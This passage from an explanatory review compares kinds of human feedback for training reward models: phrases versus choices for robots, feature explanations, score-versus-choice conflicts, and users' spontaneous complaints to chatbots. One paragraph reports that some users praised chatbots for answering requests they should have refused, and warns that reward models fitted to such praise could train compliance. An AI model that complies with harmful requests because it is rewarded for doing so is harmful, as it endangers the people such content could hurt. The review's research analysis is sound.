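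Phrases reduced the average time per answer by 11.3%. Typing took time, but people watched only one movement before writing a phrase, compared with two before making a choice. They also hesitated over choices when the two movements were nearly equal. The time saved probably depends on the length of the recordings. With the three-second clips from the button-pressing experiment, skipping the second clip would rarely save enough time to make up for the typing. Answer times also varied more with phrases, because some people wrote long sentences.

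People noticed the difference in time, but they did not find phrases better in every way:

| Number of people satisfied with the method's… | Phrases | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Time efficiency | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Adaptability | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Convenience | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The last row suggests that thinking of a phrase takes more effort than choosing, even when it takes less time. *QuickLAP* (2025) found a similar trade-off when people corrected an agent both physically and in words. Participants ranked the combination above words alone (p = 0.048) and physical correction alone (p = 0.022), but giving both kinds of input at once was not necessarily easier.

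### Why did ratings fall after five phrases?

With phrases, people rated the robot's best movement lower after ten answers than after five. The researchers had not expected this and offered two explanations. The ratings after five phrases varied widely, so with only ten people their average may have been too high by chance. People may also have been more lenient early on, as they had watched only five movements after five phrases, compared with ten after five choices.

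If the second explanation is right, it weakens the main result. Each time they rated the robot, people using phrases had watched half as many movements as people making choices, so they may have rated it more generously. The researchers could have checked this by having people rate the final movements from both methods side by side, without knowing which method produced which.

A third possibility is that the reward model really did get worse for a while. A few misread phrases could cause this when the model has only ten to learn from.

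### Choosing which movements to show

Hirota and colleagues then tested whether the robot would learn more from phrases if the program selected the movements. The program chose movements for which it could not predict the comment, but a person with a given preference would have a clear comment to make. For instance, if the program has already learned that someone wants more distance from the pan, another movement over the pan would teach it little.

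Ten new people gave 20 phrases about selected movements and 20 about random ones, and again half of them started with each type. The average questionnaire score was 8.31% higher with selected movements. Ratings of the robot's best movement were also higher, but not significantly (p < 0.33).

Selection could make little difference because the collection of recordings was small. Any two sets of 20 movements from a collection of 32 must share at least eight, and two random sets share 12.5 on average. In simulations with hundreds of movements, selection helped the reward model learn faster.

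In all three user studies, people made choices only about random pairs, even though choices also teach more when a program selects the pairs. The results therefore show only that phrases beat choices about random pairs.

### Choosing, and saying which features mattered

Another way to get more information from a choice is to ask for the reason. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, asked people to choose between two ways of driving a car and then name the feature most responsible, such as speed or distance from other cars. In a small pilot, the extra question seemed to make the choices more accurate. When one drive was better by half a point, the fitted error rates imply that people chose it 94% of the time with the extra question and 69% without it. But the pairs the program selected for use with the extra question also differed in fewer ways, which probably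 made them easier to compare.

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) also used what people left out. Participants chose between mushrooms that differed in six features, including colour, smell and weight. If someone chose a mushroom and mentioned only its colour, the program treated the other features as irrelevant to that choice. It then made new pairs by swapping the unmentioned features between the two mushrooms and recorded the same preference for each new pair.

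If the two mushrooms differ in all six features and the person mentions one, there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 ways to swap some or all of the other five, so one answer gives 32 pairs instead of one. If the person mentions three features, there are only seven extra pairs, and if they mention all six, there are none.

The inference fails when people leave out features that matter a little. For example, the chosen mushroom might be better by 3 points for colour, 2 for smell and 2 for shape, but the person mentions only colour. If the two mushrooms swapped either smell or shape, the chosen one would still be 3 points ahead. If they swapped both, it would be 1 point behind, but the program would still record it as the preferred mushroom. People often give only their main reason, so this mistake could be common outside an experiment.

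### Learning and effort in the mushroom task

Peng and colleagues recruited 36 people and divided them into three groups of 12. The first group only chose between mushrooms. The second also compared the mushrooms feature by feature, and the third did both and described which features mattered. Everyone judged 30 pairs, five for each of six reward functions.

The reward model learned fastest from the third group's answers, especially when only one or three of the six features affected the reward. This matches simulations with perfect answers, in which feature comparisons and swapping each helped on its own. The advantage per pair comes partly from asking more questions, though, because someone who compares all six features answers seven questions about each pair instead of one.

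The task also made it easy to give reasons. Participants could see the reward function and had learned to calculate each mushroom's score, so they could tell which features mattered. People judging a robot by their own taste might not know what influenced them.

The researchers compared the effort of the two groups with extra questions against the group that only chose:

| Compared with choices alone | Choices and feature comparisons | Choices, feature comparisons and descriptions |
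|---|---|---|
| Describing preferences | Harder (p = 0.02) | No significant difference (p = 0.43) |
| Frustration | Higher (p = 0.01) | No significant difference (p = 0.19) |
| Time on the task | Longer (p = 0.03) | No significant difference (p = 0.41) |

It is odd that adding a description would make the work easier. People in the third group may have compared only the features they mentioned, which would have saved them several questions per pair. Or the difference may come from who happened to be in each group. With 12 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, so descriptions may still have required some extra effort.

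A later method, presented by Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, needs fewer explanations. They trained reward models to prefer movements that handled the larger of two cubes. In one task, the larger cube was always red during training, so a model could learn to prefer the red cube instead. When the researchers swapped the colours, a model trained on choices alone judged 60% of pairs correctly. Adding the reason "the cube is larger" through an adapted version of Peng's method raised this only to 62%. The new method, which made the model account for each choice mainly by the stated reason, reached 82%, and still reached 78% with reasons for only a quarter of the pairs. Programs generated all the choices and reasons, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when reasons are vague or mistaken.

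### What short phrases leave out

Comparative phrases and named features are easier to interpret than free text because the program only has to match them to a few known properties. The robot also learns from a phrase which way to change, as the delivery van would have from "Turn right". A named feature gives less direction. If a person chooses between a fast and a slow movement and says that speed mattered, the robot still doesn't know whether an even faster one would be better.

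Parts of a comment that fall outside the known properties can be lost. In an example from *PREDILECT*, someone explained that their preferred robot "was less close to hitting a human/wall and moved at a slower pace". The language model had to sort this into distance to the goal, distance to people and speed. It recorded the greater distance from people and the lower speed, but left out the wall because none of the three properties covered it.

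The phrases used to train the spoon-fetching robot had similar limits. Each described one feature, so "go faster but stay away from the pan" would have to be split in two. Hirota and colleagues also give "Be careful around that stove" as a natural comment that their method doesn't handle, because it doesn't name a definite change. "Move farther from the pan" doesn't specify how far, or whether the robot should keep its distance throughout or only while carrying the spoon. A free critique could include all of this, if the interpreter understood it.

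People also need words for what they want to change. Most people can tell whether a robot's walk looks playful, but few know that the robot should trot instead of pace. In *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*, Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2025) asked five people to give a four-legged robot a style of walking, such as playful or nervous. When GPT-4 turned their description into a gait, the participants rated it 3.9 out of 7. Further comments raised the rating only to 4.2. Ranking four random gaits led to a rating of 4.0, but ranking four that GPT-4 had proposed from the description led to 5.5.

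## Comments, scores and rankings on chatbot answers

Developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback to train chatbots. The conversation so far is the state, the chatbot's answer is the action, and the reward model learns from people's judgements of answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes this method as an important part of training, from early systems such as InstructGPT to recent ones such as DeepSeek and Llama. People are needed to judge qualities such as whether a story is engaging, which a program can't check the way it checks a sum.

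### When scores and choices conflict

In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Bansal, Dang and Grover collected scores and choices for the same answers and found that the two conflicted more often than they matched. They used 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen crowdworkers scored single answers from 1 to 7, while thirteen others saw the answers in pairs and picked the better one or called them equal. Four people judged each item, and the researchers combined three of the four judgements. They then converted the scores into choices by treating the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one.

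| Result of comparing scores with choices | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both gave the same result | 40.6% |
| One gave a tie and the other a preference | 45.0% |
| They gave opposite preferences | 14.2% |

Scores and choices disagreed on about 60% of pairs, and in most of those cases one gave a tie and the other a preference. Scores produced more ties than choices (40.8% against 30.9%). One likely reason is lenient scoring. About 80% of answers scored above 4 and many got full marks, which left little room to separate two decent answers. When neither format gave a tie, they agreed on 66% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Agreement across all pairs was not much better than chance (kappa of about 0.11).

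Different people used each format, so some of the conflict is ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues found that one person's choice matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side called a tie. Counting the table in the same way gives 40.6 + 45.0 / 2 = 63.1%, so scores matched choices about as well as one person's choices matched other people's. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the comparison between formats combined three people's judgements on each side, which removes some noise and should have raised agreement. The format therefore probably does matter, but by less than the 60% suggests.

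Judgments by GPT-3.5-Turbo are better evidence that format matters, because the same model judged every pair in both formats. Its scores and choices conflicted on 58% of the 42,000 pairs. Again, most conflicts were between a tie and a preference (49% of pairs), and only 9% of pairs were reversals.

It is less clear which qualities each format favours. The researchers asked some annotators to explain their judgements. In one example, those choosing between answers preferred the dense one and found the other dull, while those giving scores marked the dense answer down. The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, with people scoring dense answers higher and choosing accurate ones. The conflicts also occurred mainly between answers of similar quality, where a small shift in attention can change the result.

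### The test format can change which model wins

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, using judgements from GPT-3.5-Turbo because they had too few from people. For each of 553 new questions, Alpaca wrote 64 answers and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People compared the selected answers with those from an older OpenAI model, again using either choices or scores. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's usual win rate.

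| Reward model trained on | Gain when people chose | Gain when people scored |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Choices | 11.2 | 4.3 |

The reward model trained on choices won clearly when people chose between answers, and the one trained on scores won narrowly when people scored them. The researchers conclude that each test format favours training in the same format. However, the 0.7-point lead for the model trained on scores amounts to about four questions out of 553, which could easily be chance. A safer conclusion is that the advantage of choices disappeared when people gave scores. An experiment comparing feedback channels may therefore make choices look better than they are if it both trains and tests with choices.

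### Scores and comments from 1,500 people

No annotator in *Peering Through Preferences* used both formats. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected scores and comments from the same 1,500 people, who were born in 75 countries and had 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models answered a person's first message, and the person rated each answer with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The program recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that people would not anchor on their earlier scores. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model.

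Afterwards, people wrote a comment on the whole conversation. They were asked what was good, bad or missing, and what an ideal conversation would have looked like. Comments averaged 29 words, compared with about 17 for the critiques in the grid experiment, although people there had only a ten-step route to discuss. According to Kirk and colleagues, the comments covered content and style.

The paper's three main analyses use people's opening messages and scores, but don't test whether the comments agree with the scores. Such a test should be possible, because people also rated their favourite model on qualities such as factuality and fluency. Someone who complains about invented facts, for example, ought to rate its factuality low. Comparing comments with the slider scores would be harder, since a comment covers the whole conversation and a score covers one answer.

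Kirk and colleagues asked people before the conversations to rate how important each quality was to them in general, and afterwards to rate how much each had mattered in choosing their favourite model. The two sets of ratings correlated only weakly. People may still have been consistent, because someone who values fluency can't use it to choose between four fluent answers. But the weak correlation suggests that a general description of a good answer, written in advance, may be a poor guide to which answer its writer will prefer.

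People agreed much more about the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness than about whether a model should reflect their own values. Average ratings for the first three were between 86 and 89 out of 100, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. The average for reflecting their own values was 54, with a standard deviation of 26.

Their favourite models differed too. Compared with its overall rank, one model rose seven places among people in Africa and another fell seven places among people in Asia. Differences in how harshly people score can't explain this, because the ranking came from comparing scores that the same person gave in the same conversation. Chance might explain some of it, since random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings. People in different places also talked about different things. Americans, for instance, were the most likely to ask about abortion.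 But people disagreed even when they asked the same question. Fourteen people, half of them religious, asked some version of "Does God exist?", and their scores still differed from person to person.

In the American sample, no model had more than a 45% chance of being a person's favourite when compared with three others picked at random. If all models were equally popular, the figure would be 25%. A reward model that predicts one score for everybody will therefore be wrong about many people's favourites, however carefully they score. Asking a clearer question helped in the tea-making study, but it would not settle differences in values.

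### Reasons written beside a choice

*HelpSteer3-Preference* reports much higher agreement. More than 6,400 annotators compared pairs of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no 0. They also wrote one or two sentences to justify each choice. Across 40,476 pairs, the weighted kappa was 0.890. It was lowest, at 0.857, for conversations in languages other than English.

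The researchers attribute this partly to strict recruitment, such as requiring annotators to have a relevant degree to judge science answers. But they also removed much of the disagreement before measuring it. Three to five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept only the three judgements that were closest together. For example, if five people answered −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, only the last three answers counted. If the closest three still differed by more than 2 points, the researchers dropped the pair.

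This filter guarantees some agreement, whatever the annotators do. Weighted kappa compares the average squared gap between two people's answers with the gap expected by chance. After filtering, the worst case is two identical answers and a third 2 points away, which gives an average squared gap of (0 + 4 + 4) / 3 ≈ 2.7. The final preferences had a standard deviation of 1.95, so two unrelated answers would have an average squared gap of about 2 × 1.95² ≈ 7.6. Kappa is therefore at least about 1 − 2.7 / 7.6 ≈ 0.65. Because of this, the 0.890 is a poor estimate of how often two annotators agree, though it describes the published data fairly.

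*HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier dataset in the same series, collected scores instead of choices. After similar filtering, its weighted kappa for helpfulness was 0.706, compared with 0.878 for choices in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024). This fits the prediction that people agree more about choices than about scores, but the two figures come from separate rounds of data collection. Weighted kappa also tends to be lower when most answers get similar scores.

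These figures don't measure whether annotators gave the same reasons. *HelpSteer2-Preference* used a language model to sort the written reasons by topic. Of these, 90.1% mentioned qualities related to helpfulness, 5.9% mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned factors such as agreeing with the user. The researchers take this as a sign that their guidelines, which told annotators to focus on substance, had worked. But the written reasons may leave out some of what influenced annotators, since a person can be swayed by a neat list and still write that the answer was more accurate. In PRISM, which had no guidelines about what makes a good answer, formatting had a small but measurable effect on scores.

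In *HelpSteer3* (2025), some annotators wrote feedback on an answer and others edited the answer to follow it. The editors sometimes disagreed with the feedback and made poor edits as a result. The researchers inspected a sample of these cases and found that the feedback writers were right more often than the editors. They suspect that editors had an incentive to overlook serious problems because fixing them took more work. If so, people may be less critical when they have to fix the problems they find.

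### Complaints that nobody asked for

People also comment on answers without a researcher prompting them. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for such comments in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Of the 223 usable conversations, 77 (35%) contained feedback. The table shows the 101 cases of feedback by category, with the kind of wording the researchers had in mind for each.

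| What the user does | Typical wording | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asks for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Points out an error and how to fix it | "No. I wanted you to..." | 18 |
| Points out an error only | "You're wrong" | 13 |
| Praises the answer | "Thank you" | 9 |

The researchers count all feedback except praise as negative, which puts the negative share at 91%. Chatbot users have a practical reason to complain, because a correction may produce a better answer and a thank-you will not. Silence is hard to interpret for the same reason, since a user who stops writing may be satisfied or may have given up.

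In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every message after the first in about 100 conversations and found feedback far more often. In WildChat, a collection in which people mostly used chatbots for everyday tasks, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback. Again, most of it was negative.

The difference between a third of conversations and nearly every follow-up message probably reflects both what researchers count as feedback and which conversations they read. In one conversation from the 2024 study, a user asked a chatbot how it worked and then wrote "Can I make you on my own computer?" The researchers treated this as a new request, but their detection program labelled it as a request for clarification. Even with shared guidelines, two readers agreed only partly on what was feedback, with a kappa of 0.65 in the 2024 study and 0.70 in the 2025 one.

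Detecting this feedback is even harder for programs. In 2024, a language model flagged 134 passages, including 58 of the 101 that the researchers had found. In the 2025 study, a newer model with a better prompt was correct in 61% of the cases it flagged, but it found only 36% of the feedback. The automatically collected data therefore still lacked most of what users said about answers.

Liu and colleagues found that messages leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In some of these messages, they saw users praising chatbots for answering requests that the chatbots should have refused. A reward model fitted to such praise could train a chatbot to comply with harmful requests.

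### How well do models learn from complaints?

In the 2024 study, nearly all of the benefit of training on answers that users had praised came from seeing conversations, rather than from knowing what users had thought of them. A human judge preferred the trained models' answers to those of the original models in 69% to 82% of comparisons, depending on the model, but the originals had never learned to chat. When the researchers trained the largest model on randomly chosen conversations instead, GPT-4 preferred its answers to the original's 75% of the time, compared with 78% for praised answers. Adding answers that users had criticised raised the figure to 79%.

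Liu and colleagues tried to use the wording of complaints as well as the fact that somebody had complained. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each criticised answer, either using the complaint or from the original request alone. The researchers then trained two small models on these rewrites and tested them on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and more detailed ones. Using the complaints improved results in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench but worsened them in all four on WildBench. For one model trained on WildChat conversations, the MT-Bench score rose from 6.4 to 6.9 while the WildBench score fell from 28.0 to 23.4.

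One possible cause is that this training pairs a request with details that the user only gave later. Suppose somebody asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it should be vegan. A model trained to answer the first message with a vegan recipe learns one person's taste as a general rule. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) use this example in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* to explain why they removed such feedback. A language model classified only 47.9% of complaints as applying to everybody who made the same request.

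In a reply to Liu and colleagues, Don-Yehiya and colleagues took 1,000 cases of real feedback and asked two models to improve each answer with and without the user's complaint. Including the complaint raised the share of answers that fixed the problem from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 26% to 53% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Another language model then compared the two versions without seeing the complaint. When only the version based on feedback had fixed the problem, this judge preferred it 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that feedback helps models improve their answers, but that automatic judges fail to detect the improvement.

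The first half of that conclusion is weaker than the percentages suggest. An answer counted as fixing the problem if it did what the user asked for in the complaint, so a model given the complaint was bound to have an advantage. Another language model judged whether each answer had succeeded, and its judgments on real conversations agreed poorly with a human's (kappa 0.24). The researchers also found that comparing the finished answers was too difficult for people, so we don't know whether users would have agreed with the judge. The results still give good reason to distrust earlier findings that feedback was useless, because those also relied on automatic judges. In the 2025 study, a reward model preferred the rewrites based on feedback 48% of the time when it was given the complaint and only 19% when it was not.

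### Critiques written by a model

The same 2026 paper has a more controlled experiment, but it used no human feedback. Gemini 3 Flash planted an error in a good answer, for example by deleting part of a database command so that the command would erase every user instead of only the inactive ones. It then wrote three comments on the error. One said only that the answer was wrong, another identified the problem, and the third explained how to fix it. The table shows how often each model repaired the answer.

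| Comment | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Each extra piece of information helped, and it helped the weaker model most. The three comments were about the same kinds of error, so this tests the effect of detail more cleanly than any comparison of messages that people chose to write themselves. An automatic judge was again used to determine which repairs had worked, but here its verdicts agreed well with human checks (kappa 0.81). The models only revised single answers and did not learn anything lasting from the comments.

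The experiment can't show how useful people's comments would be, because the model that wrote the comments had planted the errors itself and didn't have to find them. People have to find the error first, and they may describe it vaguely or be mistaken about it. They also usually leave out the most useful part. In the real conversations from 2024, only 18 of the 92 negative messages pointed out an error and said how to fix it.
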